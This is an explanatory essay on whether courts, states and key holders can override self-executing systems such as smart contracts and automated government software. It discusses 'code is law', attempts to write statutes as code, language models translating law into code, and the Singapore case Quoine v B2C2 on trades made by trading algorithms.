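# Can courts and states override the outcomes of self-executing systems?

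## What is a self-executing system, and what does it mean to override one?

A self-executing system applies its rules and carries out the result without any further human decision. Examples include vending machines, programs that lend cryptocurrency against collateral and sell the collateral when its price drops, filters that block a video because part of it matches a copyrighted song, and government software that recalculates a benefit and stops the payments. A court usually hears of the matter only after the system has acted. An override is any act that stops or reverses the system's result, declares it void, or compensates for it. Whether courts and states can override a system depends on its design, on who holds its controls, and on what "can" means.

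### From the vending machine to the smart contract

The computer scientist Nick Szabo brought the vending machine into this subject in *Smart Contracts* (1996), where he called it the primitive ancestor of a new kind of contract. The buyer puts in coins, and a simple mechanism hands over the product and the change. Neither side has to trust the other or sue, and breaking into the machine should cost a thief more than the till holds. Szabo proposed building contract terms into other valuable property in the same way, so that breaking the contract would become expensive or impossible. He called such contracts smart because they do more than paper ones, and noted that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied."

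Szabo based his reasoning on a distinction between reactive and proactive security. Courts and bailiffs are reactive because they act after somebody has broken a promise, while a combination lock is proactive because it makes the breach harder in the first place. Szabo wanted contracts to rely more on proactive security, partly so that small firms trading across borders would depend less on unfamiliar local law. He wrote that good design could minimise the need for reactive security but not eliminate it, and his smart contracts often had an arbitrator.

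Nineteen years later, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig discussed the same machine in a talk to blockchain developers. According to *Sydney Blockchain Workshop* (2015), a report from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, he told them that even a vending machine needs at least three bodies of law. The machine handles an ordinary sale, but when something goes wrong, contract law entitles the buyer to the drink or a refund, liability law deals with a poisoned drink, and property law protects the machine from vandals and thieves.

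### Blockchains, keys and price feeds

In 1996 a smart contract would have had to run on somebody's computer, and that somebody could have switched it off. Blockchains removed this difficulty. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers that follow common rules for what may be added. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, explain why the public kind, which anyone may join, resists interference. Every computer holds a copy. New entries go on the end, and if one operator alters an old entry, the other computers detect the mismatch. As long as one copy survives, people can rebuild the network from it. (Some companies run private blockchains with chosen operators, who are much easier to give orders to.)

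*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, a law review article, contrasts this arrangement with paper records in city hall, where a judge can order the clerk to correct the register. A public blockchain has no clerk to receive such an order.

Blockchain users control their assets with keys. A user generates a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The public key yields an address, which works like an account number. The private key is secret and is normally needed to sign transfers from that address. The network's computers accept a transfer if its signature fits the address. They do not check who signed it or whether that person had any right to the assets. Anyone who obtains the private key, including a thief, can therefore move the assets, and an owner who loses it cannot.

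The rules of a blockchain can change only if its users install new software. Those who refuse continue under the old rules, and the chain may split in two, which is called a fork. Ethereum, the blockchain on which smart contracts first became common, forked after a theft in 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund named after the term "decentralised autonomous organisation", which means a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain. De Filippi and colleagues write that no government can effectively order the erasure of an entry, which is true of a single authority giving a command but not of users acting together.

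A smart contract, in today's usage, is a program stored on a blockchain that holds or moves assets when its conditions are met. It may or may not be a legal contract. All the network's computers run it and must reach the same result, so no single operator can change or stop it. Builders often depart from this default. In an upgradeable contract, certain key holders can replace the code after launch. Some assets also have a controller. A stablecoin, which is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually comes from a company that can freeze it.

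Because every computer running a smart contract must get the same result, the contract cannot look up a market price on a website, which might give different computers different answers. Someone has to write the price into the blockchain first. A service that does this is called a price feed, or oracle, and the contract acts on the number the feed supplies, even if the market price is different.

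The video filter and the benefits software need none of this machinery. They run on computers that belong to a company or an agency, and they make automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made by software without meaningful human involvement. De Filippi and colleagues call this arrangement "rule by code", because the operator can change the program as it likes. They contrast it with the "rule of code" on a public blockchain, which binds everyone, including the people who wrote the code. The contrast is useful but doesn't fit every case, because an upgradeable contract runs on a blockchain and some people can still change it.

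### What "code is law" meant

Well before blockchains existed, lawyers noticed that software governs people. The law professor Joel Reidenberg argued in *Lex Informatica* (1997) that technical standards, system design and default settings impose rules on everyone who uses a network, just as governments do, and that policymakers need to understand and use those rules. He disagreed with the many writers of the time who described the internet as a frontier beyond the reach of government. Kaminski (2023) reads him as believing that law online was inevitable because it grows out of human practices and needs. Grimmelmann (2005) calls his article the most important precursor of Lessig's better-known version of the argument.

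That version starts from the four constraints on behaviour that Lessig (1999) lists in *The Law of the Horse*: law, social norms, markets and what he calls architecture. Law works through the threat of penalties, such as those for speeding, norms through other people's disapproval, and markets through price. Architecture is the physical world, natural or built. Nobody can see through a wall, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart. On the internet, code constrains people as walls and highways do. In *¿El código sigue siendo ley?* (2023), an interview with Joshua Dávila and Primavera De Filippi, Lessig illustrated regulators' options with cigarettes. A government can tax them, run advertisements that make smokers look pathetic, or cut the nicotine, which amounts to changing the cigarette's code.

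Unlike law, architecture can make it impossible to break a rule and justify doing so afterwards, which matters a great deal for overrides. A driver who speeds to a hospital can explain himself to a judge, but if his car cannot exceed 55, he has no chance to speed and then defend his decision.

The slogan was the title of a magazine essay, and it was a warning. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) wrote that code regulates and that people choose how it does so. He compared two designs for a digital identity certificate, one that proves only that the holder is over 18 and another that also discloses name, address and everything else on file. Both can be used to check age, but only the first protects privacy. He concluded that citizens should "interrogate the architecture of cyberspace as we interrogate the code of Congress".

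Blockchain users gave the phrase other meanings. One is that the rules stay fixed. The Ethereum developer Fabian Vogelsteller explains it this way in a 2025 documentary, and adds the drawback that nobody can repair a fault in a system that nobody owns. His remarks appear in Blockworks' *‘Code is law,’ revisited, in new feature doc*. The bolder meaning is that whatever the code permits is rightful, so a person who takes money by using a program exactly as written has done no wrong. Defendants have argued this in court. Lessig said in the 2023 interview that hearing them made him feel a little guilty. He said that code is law but not the only law, and that someone whose scheme breaks securities rules gains nothing by pointing out that the program allowed it.

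Three American lawyers, Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes, argue against the bolder meaning in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a rule counts as law only if it traces back to a source the legal system recognises. When a program moves tokens, that shows only that the move was possible, not who is entitled to them. De Filippi and colleagues start from legal pluralism, which holds that several legal orders can coexist and compete in one territory. On that view, a blockchain's rules form their own legal order alongside the state's. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups ask different questions. Reyes and colleagues ask what a state's courts will enforce, and Hart's test is the right one for that purpose. It is less helpful for deciding which rules people actually live under,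 or which they ought to.

### A loan, a wrong price and four remedies

Suppose a borrower owes $10,000 to a lending program on a blockchain and has locked up tokens worth $15,000 as security. If the tokens' value falls below $12,500, anyone who repays the debt may take them. The lenders do not know who the borrower is and could hardly sue her, so the program has to recover their money while the tokens still cover the debt. The chance to profit gives other people a reason to repay it.

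One afternoon the price feed reports $12,000, though the tokens still trade at $15,000. The lending program, running exactly as written, lets a stranger repay the $10,000 and take the tokens. The borrower keeps the money she borrowed and no longer owes it, but she has lost $15,000 in tokens, so she is $5,000 worse off. The stranger is $5,000 better off, and the lenders have lost nothing. If the price had really been $12,000, she would have lost $2,000 under a rule she accepted.

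**Stop.** The builders might have paused the program before the stranger's payment arrived, if they had kept a key for that purpose and noticed in time. Afterwards, a court can still issue a freezing order, which forbids named or unknown persons from moving assets until the court has decided the dispute, and an exchange can refuse to cash out the tokens.

A complete **reversal** returns the tokens to the borrower and the $10,000 to the stranger, and revives the debt. The stranger can do most of this by signing a new transfer. If he refuses, a court can order him to sign, but the order does not itself change the record. If he still does not sign, reversal requires action by key holders with power over the contract, or a change of rules by the blockchain's users.

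**Compensate.** The tokens stay where they are and somebody, who might be the stranger, the firm behind the price feed, or the program's builders, pays the borrower $5,000. This requires no change to the blockchain, only a defendant who is legally responsible and has money that a court can reach. The result may differ sharply from a reversal. If the tokens have doubled to $30,000 by the time of judgment, getting them back in exchange for $10,000 is worth $20,000 to her, while damages fixed as of the day of the loss are still $5,000.

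A court can **declare the transfer void**, meaning that it had no legal effect and the tokens still belong to the borrower. The ruling doesn't move the tokens, and the stranger can still transfer them with their key. But it affects people who have to obey the law, such as an exchange asked to sell the tokens or a trustee dividing the stranger's property in a bankruptcy, and it gives the court a basis for the other remedies.

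When a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts a payment, the agency itself can suspend the cut, restore the payments, compensate for the losses and treat the decision as never taken. Nothing technical prevents this, so the argument in such cases is about whether the agency must do it.

### Ability, authority and legitimacy

"Can a court override it?" therefore runs together three questions that often have different answers.

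Someone has the technical ability to override a system if they hold a control that changes the result, or can put pressure on those who do. Vogelsteller's version of the slogan is a claim about this ability, because it concerns what nobody has the power to alter. In the 2023 interview, Lessig accepted that code can create obstacles too great for a state to overcome efficiently, but insisted that a state can always do something, such as closing exchanges or pursuing anyone who uses enough electricity to suggest cryptocurrency mining. De Filippi replied that this may be power over the gateways inside a country's borders and not over the blockchain. Lessig agreed that the effect is relative, not absolute. The difference may not matter to the borrower, as long as the stranger eventually wants dollars.

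Legal authority is what the law entitles a court, an agency or a key holder to do. A court may have power over the stranger and still need a ground for ruling against him. Ruling against him is harder if the borrower agreed in writing that the feed's figure would be final. Reyes and colleagues accept that parties can make a program's execution count as proper performance of their contract, though the parties cannot contract out of mandatory rules or bar each other from going to court. Ability without authority is also common. For example, the builder of an upgradeable contract might be able to take tokens back from the stranger immediately without any legal right to do so.

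Power is legitimate when it is rightfully exercised, not merely effective or legal. If the builder returns the tokens, the borrower has her money, but every other user learns that one key holder decides who keeps what. A government that jails its critics could get an order from its own courts, valid under its own statutes, and seize an exile's savings through an exchange. It would have both the ability and the legal authority, but those alone would not make the seizure legitimate. People who want code to have the final say tend to have the exile in mind, while people who want the state to have it tend to think of the borrower.

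## Can legal rules be written as code?

The lending program in the example above applies a rule its builders invented, but governments often start from a statute and write a program to apply it. A program that matched its statute in every case would give courts little to correct. Where the two differ, someone will eventually ask for an override, so it matters how closely a program can follow a statute.

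### A tax rule as a program

Many statutes already look a little like programs. They define terms, set conditions and attach a result. The order is what troubles programmers, because a statute usually states a general rule and then takes parts of it back, sometimes many paragraphs later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, illustrate this with section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. Someone who sells their home at a profit pays no tax on the gain if they owned the home, and lived in it as their principal residence, for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the tax-free amount, raise the cap for some married couples, and withdraw the benefit from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. In simplified pseudocode, which is a program written for human readers, the rule looks like this:

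```
DEFINE  window = the 5 years ending on the date of sale
DEFINE  owned  = time within window that the seller owned the home
DEFINE  lived  = time within window that the home was the seller's
                 principal residence          <-- a person must judge this

DEFAULT    cap = $250,000
EXCEPTION  if a couple files jointly and meets the extra conditions:
           cap = $500,000

DEFAULT    tax_free = $0
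EXCEPTION  if owned >= 2 years and lived >= 2 years:

<-- how long is "2 years"?
           tax_free = the gain, up to cap
EXCEPTION  (beats the one above)
           if the seller used this rule in the 2 years before the sale:
           tax_free = $0
```

A single seller who meets the conditions and makes a $300,000 profit pays tax on $50,000 of it. If she had used the rule for another home 18 months earlier, she would pay tax on all $300,000, but the opening paragraph does not mention this.

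Logicians call this pattern default logic. A conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it, so a new fact can overturn a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Merigoux and his co-authors built the programming language Catala around default logic so programmers can write each exception next to the paragraph of the statute that creates it.

The two arrows mark human choices. Catala measures time in days, and the coder must decide how many days make "two years". Someone who lived in a house from 1 January 2023 to 30 December 2024 was there for 730 days, because 2024 was a leap year, but fell one day short of two calendar years. A US Treasury regulation settles this by accepting either 24 full months or 730 days. Without it, the programmer would have picked one, and probably nobody would have noticed. "Principal residence" is harder to code. A seller may split her week between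 two flats, and the regulation makes the answer depend on all the facts and circumstances, so a person has to decide and enter the answer into the program.

### From British nationality to French benefits

The best-known early attempt to code a whole statute began at Imperial College London in the summer of 1983. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. She used a form of the logic behind Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. Under section 1, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent is a British citizen or is settled there, and the Prolog rule is worded almost the same way. The translation came to about 500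 rules, and a part with 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

Coding the Act exposed gaps in it. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as a citizen unless someone shows otherwise, but the Act does not state when citizenship begins. The team used the day of discovery, because the day of birth may be unknown, and admitted that this only approximated the Act. They found fewer problems of this kind than they had expected.

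The Act also has vague conditions, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which the team left unresolved. The program instead gave qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The Act lets the Home Secretary extend a period from twelve months to six years, and the team added a rule that applies only if the Home Secretary decides to do so. In both cases, the program showed where a person had to make the judgement. Sergot and colleagues never meant to build a working system, and COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment from a research project on law and computing, also classes the program as a proof of concept. The Imperial group went on to smaller projects on immigration law, sick pay and pensions.

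Catala is a tool for systems that have to pay people. Its developers coded the whole French family benefits calculation, which rests on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, in about 1,500 lines including the legal text. They then compared their program with the source code of the state's online simulator and found that the simulator wrongly applied the income cap to families with one child in overseas territories. The simulator's maintainers corrected the error.

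Merigoux and colleagues attribute much of the risk to how agencies divide the work. In French administrations, lawyers write a specification in ordinary French, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute again. The specification is often unclear, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. Catala's developers want lawyers to sit beside the programmer and check each paragraph as it is coded. To test whether lawyers could do this, they gave a two-hour course to 18 law students who had never programmed and asked them to check code containing a reversed comparison sign. Seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, but five of the seven had missed the error. The developers still found the result encouraging after such a short course.

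*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the French tax administration among Catala's users. It also lists government "rules as code" programmes, which aim to produce official rules that computers can run, in New Zealand and Denmark from 2018 and in New South Wales from 2020. Denmark has put much of its effort into the statutes themselves, and its ministries must consider whether a new bill is clear enough for software to administer.

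The strongest results so far are in tax. Mlang, a tool that recompiles the French income tax code, reproduced the tax administration's own results in all 476 usable test cases for 2018 (Bae, 2026, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*). In the United States, the PolicyEngine project maintains several years of tax rules by hand and checks them against an established calculator.

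### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit looks easier to code than a tax exemption. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

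The programmers, computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, had two weeks and worked under different instructions. One group had to enforce the letter of the law, another had to enforce its intent, and a third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford University blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some programs, especially those written to the letter of the law, issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

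The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, so the differences came from their assumptions. Some allowed a margin of a few miles per hour, as police officers usually do. They also had to decide what counts as one offence. If a sensor records the speed once a second, two minutes slightly over the limit could count as one offence or 120. On hills, the test car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set to it. Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

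The participants were students without legal training, working from one commute, and nobody had to pay the tickets. Real speed cameras work because an authority has chosen the tolerance and the camera normally records a passing car once. So the experiment is better evidence about who should make such choices than about whether the rule can be coded. The researchers similarly wanted people with rule-making authority, not outside contractors, to make these decisions. They also wanted the code to be open to inspection.

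Two years later, the same four researchers argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) that legislators wrote many laws assuming officers would enforce them patchily and with some leniency. They divided enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposed that whoever automates one of these should keep or add human involvement in the others. One objection, which people raised at the 2013 conference, is that human discretion brings error, bias and corruption. A published tolerance treats everyone alike, but it doesn't help the driver rushing to hospital in Lessig's example, because that excuse doesn't depend on speed.

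### How far coders agree

Legal training reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. In an Australian experiment, three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Copyright Act into a formal notation for duties, permissions and exceptions. They first worked independently, then agreed on a common list of terms and again coded separately. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) gives the results:

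| Agreement between coders | Working alone | After agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

A shared vocabulary helped a great deal, but even then the coders wrote equivalent rules at most about half the time. The practical disagreement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because two differently built sets of rules can give the same answer in nearly every real case. The figures are also rough, because there were only three coders.

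A better test is to compare what the programs decide, and elections allow a clear comparison. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied different readings of the Italian electoral law to the votes cast in 2022. The law does not fully determine the counting method, and the study names the deputies whose seats depend on the reading. It also describes an electronic count in New South Wales where the statute was unclear about which transfer of votes counted as the "last". The official specification contradicted itself, the certified software followed the defective version, and the error changed the result of a council election.

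Bae wrote a program based on his own reading of the Korean statute that defines small and medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. He compared its results with the status that listed companies had declared in their annual reports, and the two agreed in 89.1% of 10,901 cases. The program included a transitional provision outside the main text, which let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Without that provision, agreement for 2015 to 2017 fell from 89–90% to 83–86%.

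The transitional provision is itself unclear about whether a firm that lost its protected status in 2018 then received a further three-year grace period, and Bae found no court ruling or official guidance on the question. The two readings led to different results in 189 cases. Companies followed Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other in 59. This is evidence of what firms and their advisers believed, but a court could still hold that the minority was right. From a sample of the remaining mismatches, Bae concluded that most came from missing facts, such as who owned the firm, rather than from misreading the law.

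### Language models as translators

Writing legal rules as code by hand is slow, so since about 2020 researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) turns legal provisions into Python code. Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) uses a single prompt to turn that article into both if-then rules and code. Legal experts then check and correct the output.

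Those checks matter because wrong code often runs without an error. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into code. Three of the programs ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule. Two put obligations on the wrong people, and in one of those, GPT-4's comments in the code described the right outcome. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models write far better code, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often models fail in 2026. The type of failure still matters because, unlike a crash, it gives no warning.

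Bae's experiment had four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write the Korean rule as code from different selections of legal text. No selection method proved better across all four models. One result shows how hard such programs are to check. A model that had not received the transitional provision still gave protected firms the right status until 2018, because it applied the ordinary three-year grace period to them. On Bae's reading of the law, its answers would have been wrong from then on, so a test that stopped in 2017 would not have caught the error.

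Bae also found that giving models the right provisions appeared to help more when he graded them against his own reading than against the company records. A grader who shares the programmer's interpretation can't detect a mistake in it. The same problem affects an agency that tests its software only against cases its own lawyers wrote.

### Vehicles in the park

An authority can settle some choices once, as with the 730 days, but others return whenever a new kind of case arises. Hart called this open texture, and his best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In a 1958 article and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he observed that the rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but that bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are less clear. Every general word has a core of settled cases and an outer area where people who know the language well can disagree.

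Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove the problem. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until an unexpected case arises they have not fully decided what they want. Suppose a child drives an electric toy car into the park. The legislators wanted peace and quiet, and they may also have wanted children to have fun there, but they did not have to choose between the two until this case arose. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even a rule's core meaning depends on its purpose. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule was meant to ban it.

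A programmer can replace the word "vehicle" with a list that gives a definite answer about everything on it and, if it has a default, about everything else. But an electric scooter invented later gets whatever the default is, and the memorial truck gets the answer for trucks. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that coded rules are always more specific and less flexible than the provisions they implement, which lets developers build in their own interpretation. These drawbacks are sometimes acceptable, because a list at the park gate is easier for cyclists to understand and most visitors never come near a doubtful case.

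Legislatures also use open-ended terms deliberately. German hospitals generally have to perform a minimum number of certain operations to keep the right to offer them. A hospital below the threshold may still qualify, and insurers can reject it only on "justified substantial doubts". Bae examined four years of insurers' decisions and found that the share of sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%. He thinks this standard should not be written as code, because it requires judgement and its application changed from year to year.

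### Is the code itself ambiguous?

The law professor James Grimmelmann argues in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) that code, like law, can be ambiguous. A program does something definite, he says, only because people agree on what its programming language means. On a blockchain, that agreement consists of thousands of users running compatible software. If they disagree, the same contract can do two different things. His main example is the split in Ethereum after The DAO theft, which left two versions of the record showing different holders of the money.

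There is good evidence that the meaning of a smart contract can change while its text stays the same. Ethereum charges a fee for every operation in a contract, and some builders relied on certain operations being too expensive for an attacker. In January 2019, Ethereum's developers were about to make one of these operations cheaper. They postponed the change after the security firm ChainSecurity found that it would expose a previously safe pattern of contract code to theft. The behaviour of contracts using that pattern therefore depended on a decision by people who had not written them.

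Calling smart contracts "ambiguous" still suggests more doubt than there usually is. When the three Australian coders read the same statute separately, they produced equivalent rules 3% of the time, whereas the computers on a blockchain agree about what each contract does almost every time. By Hart's standard, code has a very large core of settled meaning and a very small area of doubt. Grimmelmann's argument is sound as a claim about authority, because the people who run a network can always change what its programs do, so the text of a contract cannot guarantee its own meaning. It is weaker as a prediction that any given contract will have two plausible readings.

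In most disputes about smart contracts, everyone accepts what the program did, but the parties disagree about whether they had agreed to it. In the wrong-price loan, the program's behaviour is clear, but a court would still have to interpret the agreement between the borrower and the lenders. The code is only one piece of evidence of what they agreed.

### What can be coded

Rules translate best into code when their inputs are numbers and dates already on record and the reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Wiles explains the success of tax software this way, and adds that cheating now happens mainly before the calculation, when people decide which category a payment belongs in. Pension formulas, benefit rates and late-payment penalties also fit this description. A rule that is easy to code can still be the wrong rule, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic to spread people's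 annual income evenly over fortnights and calculate supposed debts.

Counting methods, deadlines and the length of "two years" can also go into code if someone with legal authority makes the choice and publishes it. Otherwise the programmer unknowingly makes law. Writing the code is one of the better ways to find choices the law has left open, which can in principle be fixed. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), James Grimmelmann's research agenda, makes this one of its main arguments for bringing the two fields together. Sergot and colleagues thought drafters could use coded rules to test a bill before it became law.

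Standards that call for an evaluation, such as good character, reasonable excuse or justified doubt, are hard to write as code. So are rules that officials are expected to make exceptions to, and rules that depend on a person's state of mind, which Shay and her co-authors doubted a machine could establish. A program can leave such questions for a person to answer, as the Nationality Act program did. It can also replace the standard with a number, which makes the system fast and predictable but means it gets some cases wrong.

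Language models now offer another option, since they can generate an opinion on anyone's character. This removes the technical obstacle, but the model then makes a judgement that the legislature gave to an official. Wiles objects that models interpret legal language as opaquely as people do, so the applicant would get a faster decision but no clearer reasons. If she thinks the decision is wrong, she needs someone who can check it against the words of the statute and has the power to change it.

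## What do courts do when an automated contract produces a result nobody intended?

When an automated contract produces a bad bargain, judges mostly apply rules that are much older than computer programs. Contract law has several ways of undoing a deal that both sides have already performed. Because judges developed them for people, most depend on what somebody knew or believed at the time of the agreement. Two programs that trade with each other have no beliefs for a judge to examine. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading attempt to apply the old rules to such a trade.

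### Rules made for people

The doctrine of mistake matters most here. In a common mistake, both sides make the same false assumption about something fundamental, and the contract fails. In a unilateral mistake, only one side is wrong, and the result depends on what the other side knew. In Singapore, the contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. Its courts can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Such a contract is only voidable, so it stands until a court undoes it, and a court may refuse if an innocent third party has since bought the goods. English judges doubt that this equitable rule exists.

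In 2005 the same court applied the first of these rules to buyers who ordered laser printers from a website that listed them at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Software handled the seller's side of the sales, but the buyers were people who knew the price was an error, so the contracts were void.

The mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract. In an 1871 English case, a racehorse trainer refused to pay for new oats because he had thought they were old. The sale was binding even if the farmer knew that the trainer believed the oats were old, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats.

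Misrepresentation requires a false statement that led someone to act, and a statement generated by software can qualify. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares from its website chatbot. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website.

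In Singapore, unconscionability is a separate but narrow ground for setting aside a contract. The claimant must show that the other side exploited the claimant's serious weakness, such as poverty combined with ignorance, and the other side must then prove that the deal was fair. Someone making this claim about a program would need evidence of how its builders designed or sold it.

Rectification corrects a document that fails to record what the parties agreed. It suits cases where people negotiated a deal and a programmer then coded it wrongly, because a judge can compare the code with the earlier agreement. If two programs set the terms, there is no earlier agreement to compare the code with.

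Of the grounds for refusing to enforce a contract, illegality depends least on anyone's state of mind. A loan that charges interest above a legal cap is unlawful whether a banker or a program agreed to it. Courts may refuse to enforce an illegal contract, and sometimes they also order the return of what a party has paid. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court let a man recover £620,000 he had paid towards an insider-trading bet that was never placed.

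Restitution returns a benefit that one person has gained unjustly at another's expense, for example through a mistaken payment. A valid contract usually blocks the claim, so the claimant first has to show that the contract is invalid.

### Thirteen trades at midnight

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, a trader that keeps offering to buy and sell so that others always have someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program placed orders there based on prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, was another market maker on Quoine's exchange.

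On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether, Ethereum's currency, for bitcoin. No warning appeared because the setting that produced warnings was off. Over the next six days, other traders filled most of the remaining orders.

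B2C2's software set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, the company's director Maxime Boonen, foresaw that there might sometimes be too few, so he gave the software a fallback price for selling ether. He began with a very high figure, cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether and then settled on 10, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

Around midnight on 19 April, Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, no longer had enough collateral. The calculation relied on the few prices still on the exchange, so the missing orders had caused the apparent shortfall. To repay the loans, the platform automatically began buying ether for the customers at the best available price, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades (Lord Mance, who dissented, counted seven), B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about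 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The platform did not check whether customers could pay, so it sold some 3,000 bitcoin for Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the entries, and B2C2 sued. The reversal was technically easy because the trades existed only in Quoine's own database, not on a public blockchain.

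### Why the reversal was a breach

Under Quoine's user agreement, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on another document, posted on its website a month before the trades, which allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". All five judges agreed that Quoine had not given users enough notice for that document to become part of the agreement. They also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel into the agreement, because it would contradict the irreversibility clause, which bound Quoine as well as its customers.

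Quoine therefore had to show that the trades themselves were invalid. The trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, but the court assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on its customers' mistake. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for four of the five judges, found no mistake about a term of the contracts. Both programs had done what their programmers designed them to do. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, a mistake about the circumstances, like the trainer's belief about the oats.

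The majority then considered what B2C2 knew, in case equity covers a wider range of mistakes. Boonen's software was deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), so the judges examined what he knew as its programmer. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract forms, so a trader who discovers a fault after the program is written and leaves it running to profit from the fault can lose the deal.

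The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen had chosen the fallback mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He could have known of the customers' mistake only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" of events. His email didn't help Quoine, because it showed only what he knew after the trades.

So the automated trades stood, and Quoine had breached the contract by reversing them. The restitution argument also failed, because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. However, B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back. The trial judge had refused to order delivery because bitcoin's price had risen so much that delivery would cause Quoine substantial hardship, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages. The Court of Appeal also overturned the judge's finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

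### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with his colleagues about the terms of the agreement and accepted that the mistake fell outside the ordinary common-law rule. But he would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, based on what a reasonable trader would have thought had he known what was happening. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and nothing had happened in the wider market to explain the price. A breakdown was the only explanation, and Boonen identified it as soon as he checked.

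Mance argued that the majority's test required near-perfect foresight, because Boonen would have had to know in advance that every sale at his fallback price could result only from a mistake. Judges consider the state of the market at the time of a face-to-face sale, and Mance saw no reason to do otherwise when the parties had used computers. He wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He did not think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, since the same question would arise if a mouse had caused the failure by eating through a cable.

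The majority replied that the parties had agreed to be bound by what their programs did, without reserving a right to check the terms first. Asking what a trader would have said at the time gives them that check anyway. The majority's view also protects firms that have resold what they bought, which can lose heavily if someone cancels the purchase. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges when Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court can refuse to undo a voidable contract if undoing it would harm third parties, and Quoine's case involved no such objection.

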